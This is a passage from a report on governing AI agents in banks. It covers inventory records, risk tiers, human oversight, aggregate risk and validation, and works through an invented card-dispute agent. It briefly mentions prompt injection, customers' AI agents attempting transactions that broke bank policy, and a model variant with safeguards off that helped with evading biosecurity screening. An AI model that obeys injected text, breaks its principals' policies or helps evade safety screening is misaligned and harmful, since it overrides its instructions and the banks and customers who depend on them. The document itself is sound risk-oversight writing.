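| Base model | Thirty agents share one line, so the one that pays customers looks the same as the one that drafts meeting notes | Finding everything that stops if the vendor withdraws the model |
| Configured agent | The small-business pilot disappears behind the approved use for personal cards | Recording which instructions and tools the bank tested |
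| Deployment | The bank copies the same details into several entries and may update only some of them | Showing who is affected, what the agent may do there and who answers for it |
| Running copy | Entries are out of date within minutes, and nobody can review thousands of them | Working out afterwards which copy paid which claim |

The deployment is the best choice for the main entry, because both the harm and the responsibility arise there. Each deployment's entry links to a separate record for the base model and lists the configuration as a version number. An automatic log tracks running copies, each with the identifier of its deployment.

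SR 11-7 calls for a separate inventory entry when a variation of a model needs its own validation, and this rule works well for agents too. If the bank deploys the dispute agent in Spanish as well as English, the Spanish deployment needs its own validation and entry, because test results for English claims don't show whether the agent reads Spanish ones correctly. Running the same agent from a second data centre doesn't require a new entry.

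Some agents start other agents. For example, the dispute agent might start a temporary helper to summarise a long chat history. The bank can include the helper in the dispute agent's entry if it has no tools or permissions that the dispute agent lacks. If the helper can do something the dispute agent can't, such as contact the shop, the bank should list it separately.

### A record for the card-dispute agent

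The OCC's November 2026 framework gives examiners some idea of what an agent's inventory entry could contain. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it could take, and when it needs human review or suspension. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. The inventory may then link these boundaries to the system's ownership, the source of its components, its autonomy, and its monitoring and continuity arrangements.

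The record below combines these items with the older fields from SR 11-7 and the 2021 booklet. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | AGT-0147, version 3.2 |
| Status | In use since 14 September 2026; last update 16 November 2026 |
| Purpose | Read disputes about personal cards and issue provisional credits while the bank investigates |
| Not designed for | Business accounts; claims above $500; the final decision on a dispute |
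| Actual use | About 400 claims a day, with a credit in about 250 |
| Owner | Head of card operations |
| Developer and validator | Payments automation team; model validation group |
| Base model and provenance | A vendor's language model, fixed to one dated version; link to record BM-012. The bank wrote the instructions |
| Inputs | The customer's claim; recent transactions; a fraud score (link to record MOD-0412) |
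| Outputs | A credit, a referral to an employee, and a message to the customer |
| Tools | Account lookup; fraud score; credit payment; referral to an employee |
| Permissions | Claimant's account only; one credit per claim, up to $500; no power to change addresses, cards or its own permissions |
| Memory | Notes on this claim and on the same customer's earlier claims |
| Who or what may invoke it | A signed-in customer through the dispute form; call-centre staff. No other agent in the bank |
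| Autonomy | Pays without an employee's approval |
| Human review | Signs of a stolen account; a customer's third claim in 90 days; no fraud score available |
| Risk tier | Tier, date and reasons, from the bank's tiering method |
| Validation | Completed 4 September 2026; next due 4 March 2027, or sooner after a material change |
| Monitoring | Hourly number and value of credits; employees recheck 50 claims a week |
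| Known limits | Sometimes treats a forgotten subscription renewal as fraud |
| Exceptions to policy | No cap yet on total credits per day; fix due 31 January 2027, with a manager checking the total every hour until then |
| Suspension | The duty manager or risk staff withdraw the agent's access to the payment tool, then stop new claims from reaching it. Last drill: 3 November 2026 |
| Continuity | Open claims go to the staff queue; six trained employees on call |

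The permissions row should contain only limits that other software enforces. If it also includes the agent's instructions, a reader will mistake requests to the model for hard limits. The safest way to fill in the row is to copy the settings automatically from the payment software, because a figure entered by hand may be wrong within months.

The invocation row records who or what may call an agent, because the caller can change the risk. If the bank's marketing agent could also call the dispute agent, an error in a marketing campaign could lead to payments to customers, and the people who tested the dispute agent would never have seen that kind of request. The technology department can also enforce a list of permitted callers.

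Suspension begins with the payment tool because an instruction to stop works only if the model follows it, and copies already working on a claim may not receive it. Once the bank withdraws access to the tool, no copy can make payments. Credits the agent has already issued stay in customers' accounts until someone reviews them.

Legal deadlines still apply when the agent is switched off. For debit cards, the federal Regulation E generally gives a bank ten business days to resolve a reported error, or longer if it provisionally credits the customer within that time. At 400 claims a day, suspending the agent for a five-day week leaves six employees with 2,000 claims. That backlog is worrying, and calculating it is a good reason to include the continuity row.

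A record this long makes sense for an agent that pays people, but a few lines on owner, purpose, data access and tools would be enough for one that only summarises meetings. SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 both allow the level of detail to vary. If the inventory requires 23 fields for every agent, people will fill them in carelessly or leave agents out.

### Agents that staff create without approval

An employee in the disputes department might use an AI office assistant to build an agent that reads her email, copies claims into a spreadsheet and drafts replies. It takes her an afternoon and saves her an hour a day. Because she didn't buy or install anything, the agent doesn't appear in purchasing records or on the software list. It works under her login, so its actions appear in the bank's logs as hers.

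Attestations are weak here because an employee's manager may not know about her agent, and she may not think of it as one. Searches work better if they look for access. Staff can review which applications employees have connected to their email and files, look for unusual traffic to AI companies, and check the bank's AI service bills. An account that reads 300 customer records in two minutes is also a fair sign that software is doing the reading.

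The stronger control is to require registration for access. If the bank gives each registered agent its own login, and its databases and payment tools reject agents without one, an unlisted agent can't do much through those systems. Morrison Foerster describes a similar approach in the OCC framework, where governance may rest on a complete inventory and approval authority at meaningful points in a system's life. The bank would issue the login at one of those points.

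This doesn't catch an agent that operates an employee's screen, clicking and typing under her name. It also works only if registering is quick. If approval takes three months, people whose agents save them an hour a day will keep using them without registering them. A bank could let staff register a low-risk agent in a few minutes, without punishing them for having already built it, and reserve the long form for agents that can change records or move money.

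A bank can also acquire agents without building them. A supplier of customer-service software may add one in a routine update and switch it on by default, while the bank's vendor list still shows the same company and contract. To catch this, the bank has to ask suppliers to announce such features in advance, and someone at the bank has to read the release notes.

### Customers' own agents

In October 2026, large US banks began to restrict their customers' AI agents. These personal assistants, such as Meta's Muse, can log in to websites and act for their users. *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* (Tom's Hardware) reports that banks had detected some of these agents in customer accounts, and that a few agents had tried to make transactions that broke bank policy. Banks were already rewriting their terms of service to ban such agents, according to *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal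 AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026).

Citi does not let outside AI agents log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its platforms, but customers can still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI system authorises, and believes that a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would also block outside agents. The banks also have a commercial interest in restricting agents, which they have told regulators could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

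A bank can't keep an ordinary inventory entry for an agent like this because the bank doesn't know the base model or the instructions, and the customer or the AI company can change both overnight. The agent can still affect the bank's own systems, and the OCC framework covers this risk. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's operational resilience arrangements may address outside agents that interact through its channels.

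The bank can list the channel instead. An entry for the mobile app or the dispute form would record whether outside agents may use it, what they may do there, how the bank recognises them and how it cuts them off. If an AI company uses its own credentials to connect through an official data-sharing link, the bank can also list the company and its permissions. Citi's read-only arrangement could support such a list.

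A ban makes the list less informative in one respect. Agents from companies that respect the ban stay away, while the rest use the customer's password and look like the customer, so the bank records zero agents without knowing how many there are. A bank that can't say who is liable for an agent's payment still has good reason not to allow it, but a ban in its terms of service isn't evidence that no such agents are present.

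The risk with the dispute agent is the volume of claims. A customer's assistant could go through a year of card payments and dispute every one it doesn't recognise. Forty claims at $500 each would come to $20,000, and each would fall within the per-claim limit. In the sample record, the third claim within 90 days goes to an employee, which limits automatic payments to $1,000 in that period. This control is reliable only if the payment software counts the claims.

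### How many organisations have an accurate list

There is little independent evidence on how many organisations can list their agents. Many of the published percentages come from companies that sell software for finding agents and so benefit from a low number. Deloitte's figure for mature governance of agents covers much more than keeping a list, and Deloitte sells advice on the subject. A 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, comes somewhat closer. 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used, and 34% reported a complete one. But a firm can list a system that it only partly understands, so the survey doesn't measure how many systems are missing from firms' lists either.

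US federal agencies provide better evidence, because most of them must inventory their AI uses and an outside auditor has checked the inventories. An executive order introduced the requirement in December 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the inventories in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (December 2023).

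Of the 23 agencies reviewed, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information for every use they listed. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out required items, such as whether a system was in development or in operation, and two listed systems they later decided were not AI.

In a February 2024 report, the GAO found a similar problem at the Department of Homeland Security. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told the auditors that one of them wasn't AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them but did not check whether they were AI.

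These findings mostly cover errors in the entries agencies submitted, which are easier to audit than omissions. They include no estimate of how many systems the agencies left out. They also come from inventories compiled in 2022 and 2023, before agents were common, and the agencies may have improved since. But the agencies had a legal duty to report, a standard form and far fewer systems to count than they have now. In a July 2025 report on generative AI, the GAO found that the number of AI uses listed by 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that listed uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but the inventories alone don't show how much.

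## Risk tiers

The sample inventory record for the card-dispute agent has a row for its risk tier, which determines how much checking the agent gets. Banks sort their models into tiers because they don't have enough validators to study every model closely. Suppose a bank has 600 models and 20 validators, with a combined 900 working weeks a year for validation. If a full validation takes eight weeks, validating every model would take 4,800 working weeks, or more than five years for the team. The bank would also spend as long on a forecast of branch visits as on the model that sets its capital.

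Tiering brings the work within the bank's capacity. The bank might fully validate its 60 riskiest models every year (480 weeks), give another 180 a three-week review every two years (270 weeks a year), and spend one day a year on each of the remaining 360 (72 weeks). The total is 822 weeks a year, though the plan's value depends on how accurately the bank identifies the 60 riskiest models.

### Exposure, purpose and inherent risk

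In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe the judgments a bank makes before it can sort its models. They do not use the word "tier" or suggest how many classes a bank should have.

The first concerns exposure, or how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can often measure this in dollars. A credit score used to decide who gets a card in a $4 billion portfolio has far more exposure than the same score in a $20 million pilot.

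Purpose is harder to measure. The agencies generally consider a model riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or to manage its financial risks. A model that calculates the capital needed for one small trading desk could therefore rank high for its purpose even though little money depends on it.

A model's materiality, or importance to the bank, depends on its exposure and purpose, and a high level of either can be enough to make the model material. Only after determining materiality does the bank consider inherent risk, which comes from the model's own assumptions, complexity, inputs and data limits.

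A bank might have two credit scores, each used to decide on the same $4 billion of lending. One adds up 12 facts about the borrower and was fitted to ten years of records. The other is a neural network fitted to 18 months of records from a period when few people defaulted. They are equally material, but the neural network has more inherent risk, so it presents more model risk overall. A similar network used to forecast queues at the bank's branches might be just as hard to understand, but very little would depend on it, so the bank could reasonably put it in the bottom tier.

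The agencies give no formula for combining the two. They warn that similar models at two banks may present different risks, for example if the banks use them for different purposes. A tier therefore applies to a particular use of a model at a particular bank, so a vendor can't supply the tier with the product.

SR 26-2 describes harm too narrowly. SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", but the agencies now write "adverse financial consequences" and judge materiality by a model's importance to the bank. Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool would probably have ranked low on that scale. The bank first set aside $8 million for the error, a small amount for a bank of its size, but it had foreclosed on hundreds of the affected customers. A bank that wants its tiers to reflect harm to customers has to add that factor itself.

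### What follows from a tier

According to SR 26-2, the rigour of testing, validation and monitoring should generally match a model's materiality, among other things. How often a bank validates a model may also depend on its method, on limits in the data, and on how often the model changes. The agencies leave it to each bank to decide who approves a model for use. The bank in the opening example might write its policy like this:

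| | High tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Validators repeat the developers' tests and design their own | Validators review the developers' tests and repeat some of them | The owner fills in a checklist, and validators check it |
| Usual effort | Eight weeks | Three weeks | One day |
| Full review | At least every year | Every two years | When the model's use or size passes a set limit |
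| Approval | A committee of senior risk managers | The head of model validation | The head of the department that owns it |

Under the approval row, a department head who wants a tool in use by next month can approve it herself if it is in the low tier, but has to persuade a committee that doesn't share her deadline if it is in the high tier.

### The British and Canadian provisions

The UK's SS1/23 is more explicit about tiers. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to apply one tiering approach across the whole firm and to rate each model on materiality and complexity. Materiality includes measures of size, such as the value of exposures or the number of customers the model applies to, as well as the model's purpose and importance to business decisions. Complexity covers much of what the US agencies call inherent risk, including data quality, the choice of method and how the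 bank has implemented it. For newer techniques, banks may also consider how well people can explain the model's results and whether the model could be biased.

The British regulator also expects someone informed and objective to review the tiering approach periodically. This is useful because a flaw in the approach can put dozens of models in the wrong tier, and validating those models one by one might never reveal it.

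Under Canada's Guideline E-23, an institution rates each model's risk using quantitative and qualitative factors, including the size and growth of the portfolio, the effect on customers, the reliability of the data, and the model's complexity and autonomy. Because it includes autonomy, E-23 is the easiest of the three model guidelines to apply to the dispute agent. Under SS1/23, a bank would have to account for the agent's power to pay customers in the materiality rating, since an agent that pays people isn't more complex than one that only recommends paying them.

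Counting customers is better than counting only dollars, but it also would have done little to raise the tier of Wells Fargo's tool, because the error affected about 870 customers, a small number for a large bank. Losing a home is a severe harm, so a good scale needs to consider how badly a model can hurt each person as well as how many people it can hurt.

### Classifying agents by what they can do

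Under the examiner framework that the OCC issued in November 2026, a bank may classify an AI system by the potential consequences of its failure or misuse, the degree of human oversight, and the transfer of agency, meaning how far decisions and actions pass from people to the system. The framework explicitly does not base classification on technical sophistication, which is why the OCC warns about simple rules-based agents.

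Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that a bank could consider under the framework. Most are easy to apply to the dispute agent:

- **Decision consequence, and customer and financial impact:** the agent decides whether a customer has her money back today or has to wait.
- **Reversibility:** the bank can take back a provisional credit if the claim turns out to be wrong, but the customer may have spent it.
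- **Autonomy and permission scope:** it pays up to $500 without an employee's approval, from the claimant's account record only.
- **Data sensitivity:** it reads card transactions, which can reveal a customer's medical treatment or religion.
- **Explainability and provenance:** a vendor trained the base model, and the bank can't fully explain why it accepted one claim and not another.
- **Interdependencies:** it relies on a fraud score, so an error in the score affects its payments.

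Under SR 26-2, high-risk models mostly get more scrutiny. The OCC goes further for agents, suggesting that uses with higher consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight, in addition to more independent validation. So a tier can affect what an agent may do as well as how often someone tests it.

If close human oversight puts an agent in a low tier, and a low tier requires little oversight, the bank could remove the oversight that justified the tier. To avoid this, the bank can rate the agent twice, first as if it had no human oversight and then with its controls in place. It uses the first rating to decide which controls the agent must keep, and the second to check whether they are enough. Many risk departments call the first rating "inherent risk", which is confusing because SR 26-2 uses that term for the risk in a model's design.

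The OCC includes an illustrative tiering method in the framework, which banks don't have to adopt.

The state regulators' risk tiers that Pape reported come from an AI resource for examiners that the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released on 16 September 2026. The resource covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). It is also for examining state-licensed nonbank financial companies, according to the CSBS announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

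Two agencies could sort the same agent differently. A state-chartered bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System has both a state and a federal supervisor, and only the state supervisor has published tiers that cover the bank's dispute agent. If the bank keeps the scores it used to assign its own tier, it can convert them to another scheme without starting over.

### A worked score

A simple way to assign a tier is to score each factor from 1 to 5 and combine the scores. The following example uses five factors: consequence, agency, irreversibility, lack of oversight and complexity. The method isn't any regulator's, and the scores are invented.

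A rules-based payment agent gets 4, 5, 4, 4 and 1. It can lose a lot of money, acts alone, makes payments that are hard to recover and has little supervision, but its rules are simple. A drafting assistant built on a language model gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5. With equal weights, the scores are:

Payment agent: (4 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 1) / 5 = 3.6

Drafting assistant: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 5) / 5 = 1.8

Now suppose the people designing the scheme come from a model validation team and care most about complexity. They give it 60% of the weight and each other factor 10%:

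Payment agent: 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 5 + 4 + 4) = 2.3

Drafting assistant: 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.4

The order reverses, although neither system has changed. If the other four factors share the remaining weight equally, the two systems tie when complexity has about 45% of the weight. A bank that adapts an old scheme for statistical models could easily exceed that weight, because the scheme may list complexity, data quality and explainability as separate factors that all measure much the same thing.

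Equal weights give a sensible order for these two systems, but not for some others. A value-at-risk model might get 5 for consequence, because a wrong figure can leave the bank short of capital, and 1, 2, 2 and 4 for the rest, a total of 14. An AI agent that books meeting rooms might get only 1 for consequence but 5, 1, 5 and 5 for the rest, since it acts alone and nobody checks its bookings. Its total of 17 would rank it as riskier than the value-at-risk model.

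| System | Consequence | Agency | Irreversibility | Lack of oversight | Complexity | Equal weights | 60% on complexity | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Drafting assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Value-at-risk model | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Room-booking agent | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5 |

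With equal weights, the room-booking agent ranks above the value-at-risk model. Averaging lets high scores on three minor factors outweigh a very high score on the most important one. It also treats the points as equal units, even though each point on the consequence scale might represent a loss ten times larger than the last, while a point of complexity has no such meaning.

Ranking each system by its highest factor score corrects the value-at-risk model's rank, because a single 5 puts a system in the top tier. But all four systems, including the room-booking agent, have at least one 5, so they all end up in that tier. Leaving out complexity lowers the drafting assistant to 1, but the room-booking agent still ranks too high.

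A better rule first assigns a tier by consequence score, with 4 or 5 in the high tier, 3 in the middle and 1 or 2 in the low. The system then moves up one tier if its scores for agency, irreversibility and lack of oversight average at least 4. Complexity doesn't affect the tier, but it helps validators choose tests. Under this rule, the payment agent and the value-at-risk model are in the high tier, and the drafting assistant and the room-booking agent are in the low tier. The cut-offs are still arbitrary, and a bank should try them on 20 or 30 familiar systems before relying on them.

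### Where the card-dispute agent belongs

The dispute agent's consequence score is based on an assumed scale in which 3 means a possible loss of up to $1 million before someone stops the agent, and 4 means up to $10 million. Each credit is limited to $500, but according to the sample record, there is no cap yet on total credits per day. If 5,000 customers had AI assistants that each filed two $500 claims overnight, the agent could pay out $5 million, unless the manager who checks the total every hour noticed in time. The agent therefore scores 4 for consequence.

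The agent pays without approval, so it gets 5 for agency. Irreversibility is 3 because the bank can reclaim only some credits. Lack of oversight is 4 because employees recheck only 50 claims a week. Complexity is 5. Equal weights give an overall score of 4.2, the complexity-heavy weights give 4.6, and the highest factor score is 5. The consequence-first rule also puts the agent in the high tier.

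The bank plans to add a daily cap by the end of January. A cap of $150,000 would reduce the consequence score to 3, which corresponds to the middle tier. But the other three scores average exactly 4, so the agent would move back up to the high tier. To keep it in the middle tier, the bank would also have to change how the agent works, for example by having an employee approve each credit before payment. The agency score might then fall to 2 and the lack of oversight score to 1.

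Approving 250 credits a day at two minutes each would take more than eight hours, about one full-time job. The high tier requires only eight weeks of validation a year, so the bank may well prefer to leave the agent there and let it keep issuing credits quickly.

A bank can put a dispute agent with a $500 limit in the same high tier as the model that sets the bank's capital, with the same independence and level of approval, and still test the two quite differently. The agent needs limits in the payment software and frequent tests, whereas the capital model needs economists. If the high tier is a single package of controls, there is some reason to put them in separate tiers.

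### Owners gain from a low tier

The department that owns an agent usually knows the most about it, so it normally supplies the scores, but it also benefits if they are low. In the example policy, a high-tier agent needs eight weeks of validation and approval from a committee, while a low-tier agent needs one day of validation and approval from the department's own head.

A small change to one rating can move an agent to a lower tier. Suppose the bank weights the ratings equally, the high tier starts at 3.5, and the payment agent scores 3.6. If its owner argues that the monthly report counts as supervision and lowers its rating for lack of oversight from 4 to 3, the score falls to 3.4 and the agent drops to the middle tier. The owner can argue this without lying, and a busy reviewer would probably accept it.

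An owner can also divide a system. A dispute agent that handles ten card products might appear as ten deployments, each with a tenth of the claims and possible loss. Listing deployments separately is good for the inventory, but the bank should add up their exposure before it sets the tier.

SR 26-2 mentions conflicts of interest between groups such as developers and validators but does not discuss who should assign a tier. The simplest safeguard is for the owner to propose a tier and the risk function to decide. The risk function also has a conflict, though a weaker one, because validators with a backlog benefit when a model is rated low-risk. Auditors can therefore rescore a sample of low-tier systems without seeing the original scores.

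Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that low-risk AI use should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). That is a sensible use of examiners' time, and tiering would have no purpose if every tier got the same treatment. But lighter regulation also gives banks one more reason to classify a use as low-risk.

Public evidence of banks putting models in the wrong tier is scarce. Supervisors keep most findings confidential, and no published US enforcement order seems to be based mainly on a bank putting a particular model in the wrong tier. Researchers have found that banks understate risk in the models that set their capital, where a low figure, like a low tier, saves the bank money. This makes under-tiering plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

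A bank can test its tiers by comparing how often the agents in each one cause incidents. Suppose ten of its 200 low-tier agents and one of its 20 high-tier agents caused serious incidents last year, a rate of 5% in both tiers. Either the additional controls on the high tier are working very well or the tiers don't separate risky agents from safe ones. The bank would need to read the eleven incident reports to find out which.

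Risk staff can also rate agents too high, since nobody gets into trouble for doing so. A nervous reviewer may put every agent that uses a language model in the top tier. The 20 validators in the opening example have only 78 weeks to spare, enough for nine more full validations, so any unnecessary validations beyond that would delay necessary ones.

### Tiers that go out of date

A tier that was scored correctly can become wrong as the agent changes. The dispute agent might begin as a pilot that only recommends credits, then get permission to pay up to $50, and later $500. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC framework a bank may assess each use before deployment and again when material changes occur. Raising the credit limit from $50 to $500 is clearly a material change.

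Gradual growth is harder to catch. If claims rise by 5% a month, no single month looks like a material change, but after two years the agent handles more than three times as many, even though its instructions, tools and permissions may be the same ones the validators tested. Oversight can also weaken gradually as employees come to trust a tool. Staff who once read every draft letter closely may start glancing at letters before sending them, which raises the drafting assistant's lack-of-oversight score although its software hasn't changed.

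SR 26-2 advises banks to watch for conditions that would make a minor model material. This is easier if the bank writes down measurable conditions when it sets an agent's tier. For example, the low tier might expire automatically once an agent handles more than 1,000 cases a month, gains a tool that can change records, or starts taking requests from another agent. The technology department can count cases and detect new tools without asking the owner, who may not have noticed the change.

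### Oversight that exists only on paper

Human oversight lowers a tier more easily than any other factor, because a bank can add it by writing a sentence in a procedure. If the procedure required an employee to approve every credit, the dispute agent's agency score would fall from 5 to 2 and its lack-of-oversight score from 4 to 1. Because the approval step counts twice, the agent's overall score would drop from 4.2 to 3.0 with equal weights. The consequence-first rule would still keep the agent in the high tier, at least until the daily cap takes effect.

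Morrison Foerster defines two terms that examiners use for oversight. A "human in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before the bank uses it or the system carries it out. A "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The employee's approval is a useful check only if she has enough time and information to disagree. If she has two hours a day to approve 250 credits, she has about 29 seconds for each. She can check that the amount is under $500, which the payment software already does, but she can't read the customer's account history. After a few weeks of seeing mostly correct decisions, she may stop looking for errors.

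The bank can test the reviewer's oversight directly by adding 20 claims that it knows the agent got wrong to her queue over a month and counting how many she rejects. If she approves 18 of them, the agent should keep the risk score it would have without her review. A very low rejection rate on ordinary claims proves little by itself, since the agent may be accurate or she may not be checking its work.

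Monitoring needs a similar test. In the sample record, employees recheck 50 claims a week, chosen from about 2,000 in a five-day week. Suppose the agent gets 1% of claims wrong. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them is about:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

In about three weeks out of five, the reviewers would find none of the agent's roughly 20 mistakes. The sample is good at detecting a sudden rise in the error rate, such as to 20%, but not a small persistent fault. The reviewers also check it after payment, so their review can't count as approval. The hourly check on total credits is closer to a human on the loop, provided the manager can actually withdraw the agent's access to the payment tool, which the November drill was meant to test.

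The OCC treats the degree of oversight as a possible basis for classification, and ignoring real oversight would be wrong. To avoid rewarding oversight that exists only on paper, a bank can give credit for a human check only after testing it, and remove the credit if the caseload grows beyond what the staff can review.

### Two hundred low-tier agents

Even if every model is in the right tier, the tiers don't show the bank's total risk. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk. It comes from models that depend on one another, from shared data, assumptions or methods, and from anything else that could affect several models at once.

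Suppose a bank has 200 low-tier agents, and each has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is:

200 × 0.005 = 1

This holds whatever causes the failures. But the expected number says little about what a bad year looks like. If the agents fail for unrelated reasons, such as a badly written instruction in one and a broken tool in another, the chance of at least one failure is:

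1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance of five or more is less than 0.4%. A manager can plan for this by keeping enough staff to take over one or two agents' work at short notice.

Now suppose that all 200 agents run on the same base model and can fail only through a fault in that model, which would make them all fail together. The chance of any failure in a year is then only 0.5%, but the average is still one failure a year. In most years the bank sees no failures, and its staff could reasonably conclude that the agents are very safe. If each failure costs $50,000 to put right, a year with the fault costs $10 million, and the employees who would normally take over one agent's work have to take over the work of all 200.

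Real agents are somewhere between the two cases, because some of their faults are their own and some come from the base model. The 0.5% is also invented, and a bank with a few years of records couldn't tell it from 0.2% or 1%. The comparison still matters because each agent's own score is the same in both cases, so all 200 stay in the low tier.

A shared fault can be harder to notice than an outage. A vendor's update could make the model slightly more likely to accept what customers write. A criminal could find a sentence that makes the model ignore its instructions when placed in a document or message, and the same sentence might work on many of the bank's agents. These faults could cause wrong decisions for days before anyone connects a complaint in the cards department with one in mortgages.

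Investors and regulators had a similar problem with credit ratings in the early 2000s. They treated AAA-rated corporate bonds and the AAA-rated slices of complex mortgage securities as about equally safe. The mortgage securities were safe only if large numbers of homeowners didn't default at the same time, and the rating didn't show how much their safety depended on that.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies call it sound practice to assess model risk in aggregate, but their model risk guidance excludes AI agents. The OCC's framework covers agents, but the OCC says the framework doesn't imply any requirement to aggregate AI risk. The OCC reasons that AI adds to existing risks, such as operational and credit risk, which banks already manage. That is reasonable for reporting losses, but 200 agents in a dozen departments could then contribute to several risk reports, none of which identifies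 the base model the agents share. Morrison Foerster does list concentrations among the items that banks' internal reports on AI may include.

The inventory has a separate record for each base model, and the bank can give that record its own tier, based on everything that would go wrong if the model failed in all its deployments at once. That tier should be at least as high as the tier of the riskiest agent on the model, and higher if many low-tier agents depend on it. For example, a base model used by 200 agents that each answer customers in a different product line is important even if no single product line matters much, while one used by 200 meeting-note assistants may still be unimportant.

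Validators can then test shared weaknesses once, on the base model, instead of 200 times or not at all. They might check whether a new version follows written limits as reliably as the old one, and warn every owner if it doesn't. Each agent still needs its own tests, because its instructions and tools can introduce other faults.

The bank could also divide the agents between two vendors' models. With 100 agents on each, and the same 0.5% chance a year of a fault in either model, the chance that at least one group fails rises to about 1% a year, but the chance that all 200 agents fail in the same year falls to 1 in 40,000. The expected number of agent failures is still one a year. The 1 in 40,000 figure assumes that the two models fail independently, which is optimistic, because vendors train their models on similar material and the same hostile sentence may work on both. The bank would also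 have to test and maintain two sets of instructions. The extra work is probably worth it for agents that customers depend on every day, but probably not for those that summarise meetings.

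## Independent validation

A model's risk tier determines how much validation it gets. Developers and internal auditors also check models, but for different purposes.

Before the card-dispute agent launched, the payments automation team ran it on 2,000 old claims, rewrote the instructions wherever it went wrong, and repeated this until it got 99% right. This developer testing is meant to get the agent working. The validators want to know how the agent will do on claims that nobody has tuned it for, so they run a fresh set that the developers haven't seen. It might get only 94% of those right, because the team fitted the instructions to the old ones. The auditors, who run no claims themselves, check that the validators finished before the agent went live on 14 September and that somebody dealt with the faults they reported.

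The people who use a model can criticise it too, but in SR 11-7 the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that works to their advantage. The cards department will complain if the agent sends too many claims to its staff, but it has less reason to ask whether the agent pays claims too easily, especially if another department's budget covers the losses.

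### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical review that can get a model changed. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies say that it requires reviewers with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about a change.

A validator with twenty years' experience of credit scores may lack the expertise to test an agent. She may never have tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a message or document to override the agent's instructions. A tester who has the skill but whose bonus depends on the launch date has a reason to stop looking for problems. And a skilled tester with no stake in the launch achieves little if the head of card operations can launch the agent over her objections. SR 11-7 suggested checking whether validators have influence by looking for actual cases in which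 the bank changed a model, or its use, because of validation. If the validators reviewed 40 high-tier models last year and the bank changed none of them, either the developers are remarkably good or the bank is ignoring its validators.

An outside review of a base model recently met that test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The testers had expertise and enough influence to get a change within days. But they tested for biological misuse, so a bank can't tell from their results whether the model handles refunds correctly.

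### Independence in 2011 and in 2026

Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model should by default not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it was found valid. But the OCC and the Federal Reserve didn't treat this separation as a goal in itself. They wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and they let developers do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and added tests. They also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

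SR 26-2 keeps independence as a condition of effective challenge but drops the default rule and the advice on pay. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now put the rigour of the review ahead of organisational structure. The old and new positions differ less than they seem to, since a separate department that approves every model it receives would fail under either. Structure alone isn't enough. JPMorgan's model reviewers were separate from the traders but still approved a flawed value-at-risk model shortly before the "London Whale" losses of 2012.

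Under SR 11-7, a bank that let developers validate their own model had to explain why the review was still objective. Now a risk manager who wants a separate reviewer has to explain why a review by the developers would be less rigorous, usually before there are any results to use as evidence.

Separating validation from development probably matters more for agents than for credit scores. Credit scores can be checked against whether borrowers default, which doesn't depend on who does the checking. Testing the dispute agent requires someone to choose the test claims and decide the right response to each, and a developer who does both can raise the agent's score considerably without lying.

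### The three parts, for a credit score

SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 divide validation into the same three parts.

Validators assess **conceptual soundness** by examining the model's design. They ask why each input is included and whether the data used to build the score resemble the bank's own applicants. They also run a sensitivity analysis, changing one input slightly to see how the result changes. If raising an applicant's card use from 49% to 50% of the limit triples the estimated chance of default, the model is unstable.

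**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the score gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should see about 100 defaults, though chance alone could produce 20 more or fewer. If 160 borrowers default, the score understates the risk.

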